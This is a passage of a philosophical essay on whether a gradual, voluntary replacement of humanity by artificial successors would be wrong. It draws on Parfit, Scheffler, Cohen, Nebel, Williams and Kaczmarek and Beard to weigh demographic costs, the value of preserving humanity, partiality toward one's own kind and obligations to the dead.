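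Schools would decline more slowly. After ten generations, a city of a million people would have about a thousand, with four or five human children in each school year. Successors could easily provide teachers. They could also provide classmates if artificial children grew up at the same pace as human ones, but a human ten-year-old would be lonely if all her friends finished their education in an afternoon.

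After ten generations, English would have about as many native speakers as Icelandic has now. Icelanders publish novels and newspapers in their own language, so English might still be doing reasonably well. Icelandic itself would have about 400 speakers, and smaller languages would probably have disappeared as families moved to be near other people. Successors could make up for this loss more fully than for any other, as long as they used the languages among themselves. A language that machines spoke only to the last humans would be like Ubykh when Tevfik Esenç, its last fluent speaker, could speak it only with linguists.

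Finding a human partner would be easy for centuries and then suddenly very hard. After 20 generations, there would be about a thousand people between 20 and 40 in the world, and after 25 there would be about thirty. Inbreeding need not be a problem. If every couple had exactly one child, nobody would have brothers or sisters, and soon nobody would have cousins. If nobody stayed single, the last child would be descended from everyone in the starting generation. But a young man who found none of the available women attractive would have nobody else to meet. A successor might be a good companion for him, or even a spouse, but could not be a human partner if he wanted one.

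Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended some time before the last person died. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves a few people able to feed themselves but too few to rebuild the population or continue its culture, and she doubts that their survival would comfort anyone who worries about extinction. In a peaceful dwindling, the last few people might live in luxury among successors who carried on human culture. She would presumably conclude the same about this case, because her definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as culture and flourishing.

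The last people seem to have little ground for saying they were wronged. Parfit describes a woman, Sarah, who knows that any child of hers will have a disease that kills at forty, after a life well worth living. Most of us think it is permissible for her to have the child. The parents of the last human child are in much the same position. They cannot give her a large human society to grow up in, but if her life will be good, it seems wrong to blame them for having her. The child's complaint against earlier generations is not much stronger, because if they had had larger families, different people would have met and she would almost certainly not have been born.

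Handfield gives a simple model of what the last generation lacks. The well-being of generation i is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where pᵢ stands for the goods it produces and enjoys itself, n is the number of generations there will ever be, and sᵢ(n) stands for "shared" goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose each person has 50 units of private goods, and 10 more if at least one generation follows. The last generation then has only 50. If its members have children, they rise to 60 and the children have 50 instead. Each last generation therefore has a reason to continue. Its children have no opposing complaint, since they would otherwise not exist. But somebody always ends up last.

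Extinction is bad mainly for the people alive at the end, so on this model it is better if there are few of them. In Parfit's thousand-year case, the last generation numbers eight billion, and together they miss 80 billion units. If each generation is half the size of the one before, the last might number eight people, who together miss 80 units. Slow dwindling therefore has a real advantage over a case where everybody stopped having children at once. But the model leaves out the burden of care and the shortage of partners that the halving causes.

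### Scheffler's infertility scenario

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that the end of humanity would take away far more than a sixth of what we value. He gave a set of lectures the title of the "afterlife", by which he means the lives of the people who will exist after we are gone. He does not believe that any of us survives death.

In Scheffler's infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone now alive can live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists the activities that Scheffler expects to lose their value for us. The list starts with medical research, political reform, building roads and protecting the environment, which all obviously look to the future, and extends more tentatively to music, philosophy, and even food and sex. A course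 handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes James's description of people in such a world suffering from lassitude, vague illness and a permanent headache. We also value traditions partly because we see ourselves as custodians who will hand them on, which we can't do if nobody comes after us.

Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. In a passage that Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes, he does not deny that people are often selfish. But he says most of us manage to live busy and worthwhile lives while knowing that we will die, and he thinks this would be much harder if we knew that humanity was about to disappear.

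This is partly a prediction about psychology, and it may be too gloomy. A researcher whose cancer treatment was fifty years from completion would have little reason to continue the work, but a nurse would have as much reason as ever to relieve a patient's pain. People might replace their long projects with short ones and still be sad that nobody would come after them. It is also hard to tell from the novel how much of the characters' misery is about posterity. They have lost the chance to have children, and they expect to grow old with nobody young to look after them. Either loss would make people miserable even if humanity were thriving on another continent.

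Choosing not to have children does not in itself protect people from the loss Scheffler describes. Many people today are happy without children, but other people's children will inherit today's libraries and medical cures. If Scheffler is right, many of these childless people depend on there being future generations, and might realize this only if everyone else also chose not to have children.

But a slow decline should postpone the loss. An engineer who builds a bridge in the third generation of the halving population can expect humans to survive for another eight centuries. Handfield assumes that our projects need a substantial but finite future to be worthwhile, in which case only the last few generations would suffer. He mentions that Scheffler hints at the more extreme view that we need infinitely many descendants. That view would prove too much, because the universe will not support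 life forever, so every human project would already be in the same trouble as the ones in the novel.

### Would non-human successors do instead?

If people need someone to come after them, Handfield thinks those successors must be culturally continuous with us but need not be human. If unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy happened to produce exactly the art and science we hope our descendants will produce, he says, that would do nothing for us, because none of it would have come from us. He suggests that continuity could be a matter of degree, so that culturally closer heirs contribute more to our well-being than distant ones.

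Finneron-Burns rejects broad definitions of humanity, such as Toby Ord's and Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom's covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. She thinks humanity would end if uploads or artificial intelligence replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. Using a distinction from Bernard Williams, she argues that it may not matter to the universe who writes the symphonies, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with other humans.

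What people need from their successors depends on the project, though. A mathematician who hopes that somebody will finish her proof needs successors who understand it and care whether it is true. Someone who has spent forty years trying to cure a human disease gets nothing from successors without biological bodies. The members of a village choir need successors who will sing, and probably ones who learned the songs from them and like singing. A machine that kept perfect recordings of the choir would preserve the music without continuing the tradition. A grandmother who wants her family to go on may accept an artificial grandchild she has helped to bring up, but not a stranger with the same program.

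Successors would therefore need to learn from humans and to value at least some of what they learned for the reasons humans do. They would also need to be free to change what they inherited, as human children are, or they would be closer to caretakers than heirs. Handfield notes that later generations can also take value away, for example by destroying great art or committing terrible injustices. He finds it improbable that one human generation would differ so sharply from the last. This is less reassuring for successors, because their makers could give them entirely new values in a single generation.

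### What difference does a slow pace make?

Doing something wrong slowly does not make it permissible. A company that took a farmer's land without his agreement, one field a year for thirty years, would still have stolen the farm. Likewise, successors who killed a few humans every year for a thousand years would commit as many murders as if they had killed the same number in a week.

But a gradual decline can prevent some wrongs. If each generation is half the size of the last, the population falls by about 2.3% a year. In a steady workforce with forty-year careers, about 2.5% of teachers retire each year, so schools could shrink as fast as the population without dismissing anyone. If the number of children halved every five years, it would fall by 13% a year, and most of the job cuts would have to fall on teachers who had expected to stay. A gradual decline also disappoints fewer expectations,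 since people born into a half-empty city can plan their lives around it.

Gradual dwindling also leaves time to change course. If the 7,600 people alive after 20 generations decided that dwindling had been a mistake, they could have four children per couple and return to eight billion in another 20 generations. In Parfit's thousand-year case, people who regretted the choice after a century could not reverse it. The chance to change course is worth much less if successors have meanwhile filled the empty land and do not intend to leave.

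The drawback is that people may not notice they have anything to decide. At one child per couple, they could see the change within their own lifetimes. If couples had 1.9 children on average and all of them survived to have families, each generation would be 5% smaller than the last, and humanity would take about 4,000 years to fall from eight billion to eight million. No particular year would be a sensible time to debate ending the human race, even though any debate about the decline would be about that.

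### Choices that add up, and choices people learn to make

An outcome can result from free choices without anyone having chosen it. Suppose every couple would rather have one child than two, because the expense and lost sleep of a second child would lower their well-being by 10 units. Each couple would gain 30 units from living in a world with a stable human population, but whether the population is stable depends on what hundreds of millions of other couples do.

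| | Other couples have two children | Other couples have one child |
|---|---|---|
| This couple has two | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| This couple has one | 30 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, this couple is 10 units better off with one child. Every couple can reason the same way, so they all have one child and each ends up with 0 units, when each could have had 20. Each choice was voluntary, but nobody wanted the result. No couple has seriously wronged its neighbours either, since a single extra child would have made no noticeable difference. Economic incentives could take away human influence in much the same way.

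So each couple's free choice does not show that people consented to the end of humanity. They might have consented if asked together, as in Parfit's case, where everybody wants the long life and gets it, but in the example they would have refused. If they asked for a way to act together, such as generous payments to parents, and a government that preferred successors blocked it, they would have a complaint against the government even though nobody had forced them to do anything.

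Humanity could also keep dwindling because later people came to want it. A girl in the eighth generation might grow up with two artificial brothers, artificial teachers and no human friends. At thirty, she finds pregnancy repulsive and adopts an artificial daughter. Nobody has pressured her. Brian Barry's worry about people who learn to be content with plastic trees seems to apply to her, but it is hard to say what has gone wrong. All children learn much of what they want from the people around them, and those who grow up in large religious families often want large families.

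How much we should trust the girl's consent may depend on who formed her preference and what they gained by it. If her parents loved their artificial sons and she picked up their attitude, her wish seems as much her own as anyone's. If successors ran the schools, wanted the land that human children would need, and taught her that human birth was disgusting, we should trust her consent much less. It may also matter whether she had a real chance to see another way of life, and whether she would still want the same thing if she knew how she came to want it.

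The non-identity problem makes it hard for her to complain that earlier couples had small families, because she would not exist if they had had larger ones. It does not excuse her teachers, because she already existed when they decided what to tell her. If they deliberately taught her to despise something that would have made her happy, they made her life worse and wronged her, even if she never finds out.

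## Is there reason to keep humanity even if something better could take its place?

Suppose the last humans die content after long lives, and their successors live better than any human ever did. Perhaps nobody has a complaint. Someone could still think humanity should have continued, for either of two reasons that don't depend on anyone being worse off. The first is that we should keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with a better one, and the second is that humanity is our own kind.

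### Cohen and his college

The first reason comes from an unlikely source, the Oxford Marxist G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. One of his favourite examples was All Souls, the Oxford college where he was a fellow. All Souls has no undergraduates and a great many old customs, and Cohen enjoyed the joke about how many of its fellows it takes to change a light bulb. (The answer is "Change?")

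Suppose All Souls College could close and spend its endowment on a new institute whose scholars would write slightly better books. If only the quality of the books mattered, the fellows should vote to close. On Cohen's view, they have a reason to refuse, because they should care about All Souls itself and not just about the scholarship it produces. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes a passage where Cohen makes the same point about sculpture. Cohen says that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a somewhat better one has treated the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

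Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. A thing has particular value for people who value it as the particular valuable thing it is. It has personal value for a person who values it because of its special relation to them. Cohen had used the same ordinary pencil eraser for decades and did not want a new one. All Souls College had both kinds of value for him. A historian in Peru who has never visited Oxford can recognise the particular value of All Souls, but she has no reason to treasure Cohen's eraser. Cohen also briefly considers the idea that we must accept some things as given.

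All Souls has existed since 1438, and nearly everyone who ever belonged to it is dead. So a conservative of Cohen's kind can preserve something whose members keep changing. New generations keep humanity going much as new fellows keep the college going. A successor population would be more like the new institute. Even if it did everything better, the loss of humanity would be a reason against the exchange.

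If humanity has particular value, its successors would also have a reason to preserve it, just as the Peruvian historian has a reason to want All Souls to survive. If humanity has only personal value, only humans have a reason to preserve it, and that reason may disappear with them.

Conversion is harder for a conservative to judge, because Cohen's principle requires us to preserve humanity but doesn't specify which changes humanity could survive. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancing people. But a conservative need not oppose every change. All Souls College remained the same institution after it elected its first woman in 1981. A cure for dementia would preserve valuable things that we now lose, whereas turning everyone into software might end the humanity we meant to improve.

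### What exactly should we preserve?

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but he doubts that this alone gives us a reason to refuse a swap. Suppose you treasure a dress for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it in acquiring another, equally good dress of hers. It isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful.

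He also finds that Cohen's principle protects some of the wrong things. It would protect a pleasant sensation because the sensation is good in itself, but nobody should hold on to one when a slightly better one is available. And if All Souls turned itself into a Christian rock label with some value of its own, the principle would favour keeping the label and give no reason to restore the college. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the principle against replacement, because it protects humans only until they are replaced. After that it protects the successors, even if they obtained the Earth by killing everyone on it and somebody has found a way to bring humans back.

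Nebel therefore distinguishes three versions of conservatism. Cohen's is "existential", because it applies to anything valuable that exists. Samuel Scheffler, who argued that many of our activities would lose their point without later generations, holds an "attitudinal" version, on which we have reason to preserve a valuable thing because we value it. He thinks we can value only things we are acquainted with, so we can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Nebel's own version is "object-affecting". The table shows how all three apply to a humanity that is dying out because everyone freely chose to have few children.

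| Version | What we have reason to preserve | What follows for a humanity dwindling by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | Existing things that are valuable for more than their usefulness | There is a reason to keep humanity going, whatever people now want |
| Attitudinal | Valuable things that we value | People who value humanity have a reason to keep it going, and people who have stopped caring do not |
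| Object-affecting | Things worth caring about for their own sake, when and because lasting is good for them | There is a reason to keep humanity going only if its survival is good for humanity itself, apart from its members |

In Nebel's version, people have status-value, meaning that they are worth caring about for their own sakes, which is why we have reason to want their lives to go well. Some philosophers instead treat goodness as a quantity that happens to be in one person's life or another's, so it can be preserved through replacement, just as no mass is lost when one three-gram weight replaces another. Nebel finds this view deeply unattractive. A dead person's well-being was good for that person, and someone else's well-being doesn't restore what that person lost.

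He adds a principle that many philosophers accept, that it cannot be better for someone to exist than never to have existed. So our concern for the good of things that matter gives us no reason to create more of them. If humanity has a good of its own, extinction could be bad for humanity, whereas successors that nobody built would have lost nothing. Parfit would have disputed this asymmetry, because he believed that being brought into existence can benefit someone.

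Nebel's argument works only if replacement makes something worse off, though that need not be a person. He favours a broad view on which artworks and friendships, and perhaps natural kinds such as species, can fare well or badly, but he doesn't insist on it. If only conscious beings can fare well or badly, the argument would count against violent replacement, which is bad for the people it kills, but not against voluntary dwindling.

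### Bad arrangements and much better ones

Cohen, who defended conservatism while remaining a socialist, applied his principle only to what is valuable. This is a reply to the common complaint that conservatism protects bad arrangements. A plantation owner in 1850 could have praised the manners and architecture of the American South and asked why anyone should sacrifice them for a better society, but Cohen's principle would not protect slavery, because slavery was not valuable. Nebel's starker example is the Nazi Party. Things can go well or badly for the party, but we have no reason to want them to go well, because it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

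Humanity has produced concentration camps as well as string quartets, and Shiller thinks artificial beings could be free of our cruelty. But a conservative can try to reduce human cruelty while keeping humans, just as the South could abolish slavery and keep its verandas. Our cruelty is a strong reason against keeping humanity only if our worst traits can't be reformed, or if reforming them would change us so much that it amounted to replacing us.

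It is harder to say how much better a replacement must be before we should accept it. Cohen's bias is "non-absolute", according to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book that contains his essay. But in an early draft, quoted by the blogger Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen tells readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths.

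Suppose the bias means that we replace an existing thing only if the new one is more than 1.5 times as valuable. In the earlier example where humans enjoy 5 units of well-being a year and successors 6, the successors are only 1.2 times as well off, so we would keep humanity. If the successors enjoyed 8 units, we would replace it. Shiller's case would far exceed the threshold. In the earlier farm example, replacing a family of four with a hundred artificial people would produce 25 times as much well-being if their lives were equally good, so only a very strong bias would keep the family there. Cohen's argument is therefore strong against replacing us for a slight gain, but weak against replacing us for a very large one. The rights of existing people, by contrast, don't weaken in this way as the successors' lives improve.

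Many economists and philosophers would call it a mistake to keep humanity when something better could replace it, because they assume that favouring the status quo is irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that favouring the status quo can be fully rational, and that a bias towards existing things of value may justify it. Such a bias doesn't imply that humans are superior. If happy machines had always lived on Earth, the same bias would count against replacing them with humans.

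A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might try to explain the bias away. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that many of Cohen's cases depend on historical significance, which can itself make a thing valuable. An old college would then be worth more than a new one that does the same work, and humanity more than a population that began last year. This is plausible for colleges, but it would protect humanity only temporarily, because successors would acquire a history of their own, and a museum or a few thousand surviving humans might preserve much of ours.

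Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more modest basis for conservatism. We become attached to valuable things that are part of our lives, and even to things of fairly neutral value, and losing them hurts. This gives us a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. It is a good reason not to take human society away from people who love it. But if humanity dwindles over a thousand years, and each generation grows up a little more attached to successors and a little less to humans, there may be no generation that finds the loss very painful.

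### On our own side

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own kind in "The Human Prejudice", an essay that appeared after his death in 2003. Critics call such loyalty speciesism and compare it with racism. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and sets out Williams's reply. Williams argues that we don't have to believe humans are important to the universe, because nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans are important to us, and he thinks that is enough to explain why we give them special consideration.

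Critics of giving weight to being human usually want us to care about something else, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why these should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we care about them, we care about being human too. If the critics reply that a world with rational beings is simply better, they are again judging from a cosmic point of view, which Williams thinks doesn't exist. In the University of Oregon's description of his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says their mistake involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". *The Point of View of the Universe*, a later book by Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, is named for the perspective he rejects.

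Williams may have dismissed his critics too easily. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* include the objection that his critics don't need a cosmic viewpoint any more than he does. Someone reasoning from within human life can start from the premise that suffering is bad whoever suffers. The notes also raise the question of why partiality towards humans should need no justification when other kinds of partiality do. So Williams has shown that loyalty to humanity doesn't rest on an error about the universe, but not that it is justified.

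Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us, or at least painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Grau takes the second plan, a kind of forced conversion, to be the difficult case. Williams suspects that people who care only about rationality and happiness would have to collaborate with the aliens, because by their own standards any urge to resist might be one more self-serving bias. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) reports that, for Williams, the only question left would be which side you are on. He warns that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". This warning seems to apply to writers who dwell on how badly evolution made us and then propose a replacement.

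But someone can resist the aliens without being loyal to the human species. If the aliens plan to kill us or alter our minds against our will, we may defend ourselves, as may any other creature in our position. To isolate loyalty to the species, we need a case in which the aliens want only to settle here after humans have died out peacefully, and we still wish there would be humans here instead.

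In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares replacing humanity to replacing her family. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She concedes that it would be hard to defend a theory on which only biological humans have value. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own relatives, and she argues that successionists ask her to give up this preference.

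The comparison has the same problem as the alien example, since killing or sterilising people is wrong whether or not we love them. But it still works without the killing or sterilising. A widow might have one childless daughter and a house that will eventually pass to delightful strangers. She can wish for grandchildren without believing they would be nicer than the strangers, and nobody would call her a bigot for wishing it.

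Extending this from a family to a species is harder, because the widow knows her daughter, while nearly all of humanity are strangers to her. Panickssery says that her preference is biologically hardwired, but if so, a preference for relatives over other humans is hardwired too, and that could divide humanity as easily as unite it. The origin of a preference also doesn't tell us whether to act on it. One reader of her essay replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it.

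### When is partiality a prejudice?

Julian Savulescu, who thinks we would have duties to radically enhanced beings, argues that a racist could use "he's white" exactly as Williams uses "it's a human being". According to Grau, Savulescu considers species membership arbitrary because it depends only on which creatures can interbreed or on some genetic structure. Shiller's view that it makes no moral difference whether a child is made of silicon leads to much the same charge, since a couple who turn down an artificial child because of its material would then resemble a couple who turn down an adopted child because of her skin color.

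Savulescu asks us to imagine learning that half of the people around us are silicon-based and always have been. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that the ordinary idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, matters to us rather than the biologist's concept of a species. He thinks our silicon neighbours would turn out to be human in that ordinary sense.

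This is a good defence of Williams, but it changes what loyalty to our own kind requires. If a silicon neighbour can be one of us, perhaps an artificial daughter can be too, and our own kind might carry on in a world of such daughters. A vast intelligence with no body and no childhood would be much harder to count as one of us.

A person can be prejudiced without holding false beliefs, such as the belief that other races are less intelligent. An employer who believes nothing false about black applicants but still hires only whites is plainly prejudiced. His partiality is wrong because it denies people something he owes them. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but if he is an examiner he may not raise her marks. By the same standard, humans may prefer to have human children and leave them their homes, but they may not enslave conscious machines for not being human.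 Successors likewise may favour their own kind in many ways but may not deny us what they owe us, unless their greater abilities give them a higher moral status, which is a separate dispute.

Refusing to create somebody is also different from mistreating somebody who exists, as the employer does, because a decision never to build successors has no victims.

Partiality can seem ugly even when it has no victims. Suppose a man deplores interracial marriages because he wants his race to continue, but he never interferes with anyone's marriage and treats everyone fairly at work. Most of us would still call him prejudiced. Few people would say this about a man who was sad that the Ubykh language was dying out and wished that more children would learn it. A language is something people use and love, and anybody can learn it, whereas a race is little more than ancestry and appearance.

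Williams compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. Loyalty to humanity is most defensible when it resembles the wish to save the Ubykh language. But if we want a shared way of life to continue, some successors could continue it. They could learn Ubykh, and they might grow up in human families, love human music and think of our history as theirs. If we would reject even these successors because of their ancestry or what they are made of, it is much harder to say how we differ from someone who deplores mixed marriages. One possible answer is that bodies matter far more to human life than skin colour does, because we share the experiences of being born, getting hungry and growing old. That might justify preferring heirs who share such experiences, though a biologically enhanced human who never aged would lack some of them.

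Panickssery would accept descendants very different from herself if the change were gradual and each generation endorsed the one that grew out of it, as humans grew out of apes. She contrasts this with a case in which apes raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. The objection to the llamas is partly that they sterilise the apes and partly that they aren't descended from them. It can't be their character, because she stipulates that they are good.

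### Heirs for a doomed humanity

If human extinction were unavoidable, we might still care about what came next. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) restate their proposal for a case in which Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. Beforehand, we would prepare silicon successors with human-like thinking and as much knowledge as possible. These would be AI systems with the dispositions we consider our best and fewer of our selfish and aggressive tendencies. They would not be uploads, which Lavazza and Vilaça think would be difficult to make.

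People would disagree about which dispositions those are, and Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that machine learning might make the selection less controversial. This seems optimistic, since somebody has to decide what the system learns from. Lavazza and Vilaça don't promise a perfect society, because the successors would need some freedom to adapt to a changing planet and nobody could predict how they would behave.

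The philosopher Alexandre Erler objects in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that creating successors as insurance against extinction may accept extinction too soon, when the money could go into preventing it, including through work on AI safety. He also doubts that the plan would work if AI caused the catastrophe. A hostile superintelligence might stop the successors from taking over, and a friendly system strong enough to protect them could presumably protect us too. Still, he thinks it fair to reply that prevention might fail, and that refusing to plan for failure could be irresponsible.

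Suppose the chance of human extinction this century is 10%, and we can spend a certain sum in one of two ways. We could reduce the chance to 9%, or we could build artificial heirs that would have a 50% chance of working if we went extinct. Let v be the value of the heirs' future as a fraction of the value of ours. Prevention adds one percentage point to the chance of a human future. Building heirs adds the equivalent of 10% × 50% × v, or 5v percentage points. On an impersonal view, the heirs are therefore the better investment if their future would be worth more than a fifth of ours. But prevention would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, while the heirs would save none of them. If we owe more to people who exist than to beings we might create, we should pay for heirs only with what is left after we have done what we reasonably can to prevent extinction.

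The value of v depends heavily on whether the heirs would be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think that even unconscious heirs could have instrumental value, because they could bear witness to the good things humans did and might develop conscious machines or restart the natural processes that once led to conscious life. They mention a study in which the AI system ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly chosen people in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation. The study provides some evidence that machines can acquire human dispositions, but almost no evidence about whether they feel anything.

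Erler considers the possibility that we could survive as unconscious machines, if survival only requires a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, and these don't require experience. He isn't persuaded that this would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years as something like a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a novel that no one would ever consciously read. A planet of game-playing programs that kept improving with nobody aware of it seems just as empty. He concludes that the proposal is much stronger as a case for conscious successors, although trying to create them would raise its own ethical problems.

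Unconscious machines might still be useful to someone who wants humanity itself to continue. Nebel thinks we would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* if we could, and we might have a similar reason to bring back humanity. Suppose machines stored frozen human embryos, waited ten thousand years for the planet to recover and then raised the children. They could do this without feeling anything, though the first children would have no human parents to bring them up.

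## What is owed to predecessors after they have died?

More than a hundred billion people have died, and everyone alive today will have died too by the time a slow replacement is complete. They leave promises, wills, graves and unfinished work, and some of them gave up a great deal so that later people could live better. A replacement that suited every living person might still wrong the dead, if that is possible.

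### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will publish her poems, then burns them after the funeral. Most of us think he has done wrong, but his sister no longer exists, so it is hard to say whom he has wronged. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) traces the difficulty to Epicurus's argument about death: a harm needs somebody who suffers it, and a dead person no longer exists, so nothing that happens after her death can harm her.

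In the 1970s, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that, strictly speaking, we harm interests, which can outlast the people who had them. He withdrew this in 1984 because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right", and adopted an account like the one George Pitcher defended in an article that year. Pitcher distinguished the dead "post-mortem person" from the "ante-mortem person" who was once alive, and thought the ante-mortem person was the victim (Hauskeller 2017). The poet wanted readers while she was alive, and her brother has made it true that her wish would not be fulfilled.

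Pitcher answered the objection that the fire seems to harm her backwards in time by arguing that later events often determine what is true of earlier ones. If the world is destroyed under the next American president, the current president is already the second to last, although nobody knows it yet.

The best support for this account comes from cases involving living people. Thomas Nagel considered a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. He seems unfortunate even if he never finds out. If a betrayal he never feels can be bad for him, it would be odd for the same betrayal to become harmless the day after he dies. A hedonist, such as Singer in his later work, would have to say that it was harmless even while he was alive.

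But the dead no longer want anything, and we often ignore desires that people no longer have. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son decided that he wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, nobody needs to persuade him. Defenders of posthumous harm reply that the poet wanted readers whether or not she would be there to want them, whereas the boy presumably wanted the ride only if he would still enjoy it. Heathwood supposes that the boy wanted the ride even if he wouldn't enjoy it, and still finds it implausible that missing it would be bad for him. This suggests that frustrating a desire is not enough to harm someone. The poet's wish might count for more because it was an adult's considered wish about her life's work.

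Others deny that the dead have interests. Geoffrey Scarre's *The vulnerability of the dead* begins with the common-sense case for this view. A mother wants her children to be virtuous citizens, and after her death they become layabouts or bank robbers, but this seems to happen too late to affect her life. Ott's *Are There Duties To The Dead?* describes a Mrs White, who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat, and her son Jimmy, who wonders whether he may sell it. Ott thinks Jimmy has no duty to keep it going, because there is nobody he could owe it to.

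People who agree with Ott need not approve of burning the poems. Ernest Partridge, who also thinks the dead are beyond harm, argues that living people have good reason to keep up a practice of honouring the wishes of the dead, because they want to be able to make wills and rely on promises about what happens after they die. This explains why the brother acts wrongly among people who all expect to die and be succeeded by others like themselves. The argument would give successors who never died much less reason to honour such wishes, since they would have no last wishes of their own to protect.

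In *Real Rights* (1995), Carl Wellman took a middle position. He denied that the dead have rights but thought that a duty can outlive the person it was owed to. If a poet's brother promised her that he would publish her work, her right while she was alive gave him a duty to do so. Her right ended when she died, but his promise still bound him. Levenbook goes further in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, where she argues that a living person's right determines which later acts would respect or violate it, and that the person's death doesn't change this.

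Wellman's position explains why we should keep promises to the dead, but it may not imply that the dead have a complaint when we break them. If it doesn't, it is little help to someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim, on which an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Pitcher and Levenbook do identify someone who is wronged, and the best-known argument that human extinction would wrong the dead depends on there being such a person.

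### A liver for Jeff

In Parfit's thousand-year case, everyone freely chooses a long life without children, and nobody seems to have a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that our forebears who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity do have one.

The main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is very sick through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no obligation to help, gives him part of his liver, shortening his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff broke no promise, and staying sober would not have given Michael his ten years back. Yet Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, because he wasted a sacrifice that could have given him decades of life. A beneficiary's later actions can make a sacrifice more or less worthwhile.

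Michael may still be alive when Jeff dies, so the example doesn't by itself show that we can wrong a dead benefactor. But if Michael had died during the operation, few of us would think Jeff was now free to drink.

Kaczmarek and Beard's Unfinished Business Account applies when someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. During the siege of Leningrad, at least nine workers at the city's plant institute starved to death while guarding a collection of seeds and tubers, much of it edible, that they were saving for future harvests. On this account, we would wrong those workers if we let humanity die out and nobody planted the seeds again.

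Sacrifices often come to nothing through bad luck. If Jeff stays sober but a bus kills him after four months, Michael's gift has achieved no more than in the case where he drank, but Jeff has not wronged Michael. The account can allow for this because, under it, beneficiaries are at fault only for failing to promote a good they could have promoted. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, many past sacrifices would become less worthwhile, but no one would be to blame unless we had seen it coming and done nothing.

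Most of our ancestors probably never thought about the distant future. A farmer who ruined her back clearing a field was thinking of her children, and perhaps of theirs. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a later reply to a critic, Kaczmarek and Beard say that the duty comes from the moral reasons a benefactor's sacrifice gives to those who benefit, not from the benefactor's wishes, dreams or hopes. This helps with the farmer, whose field may have fed people she never imagined. Her case fits less well with the requirement that benefactors reasonably judge what their sacrifices will make possible, because a judgment about next year's harvest doesn't extend to the year 3000. However, the argument needs only some forebears who thought that far ahead, since one genuine complaint is enough to satisfy the No Complainants Claim.

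If sacrifices create duties, earlier generations could also coerce later ones. A fanatic, for example, might try to commit his descendants to a holy war by dying in one. Kaczmarek and Beard set two limits. First, people can't oblige others to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves. Second, our obligations to the past should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. The first limit offers little protection, because many forebears gave up everything. The second is much stronger and would excuse, for example, a woman who doesn't want children. But it would apparently also excuse a whole generation who sincerely preferred the thousand-year life, which is the kind of choice the argument was supposed to condemn.

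### How much do we have to do with a gift?

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, raises two further objections. One is about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns denies that they have betrayed her trust, since they never agreed to anything, and we have no agreement with our ancestors either.

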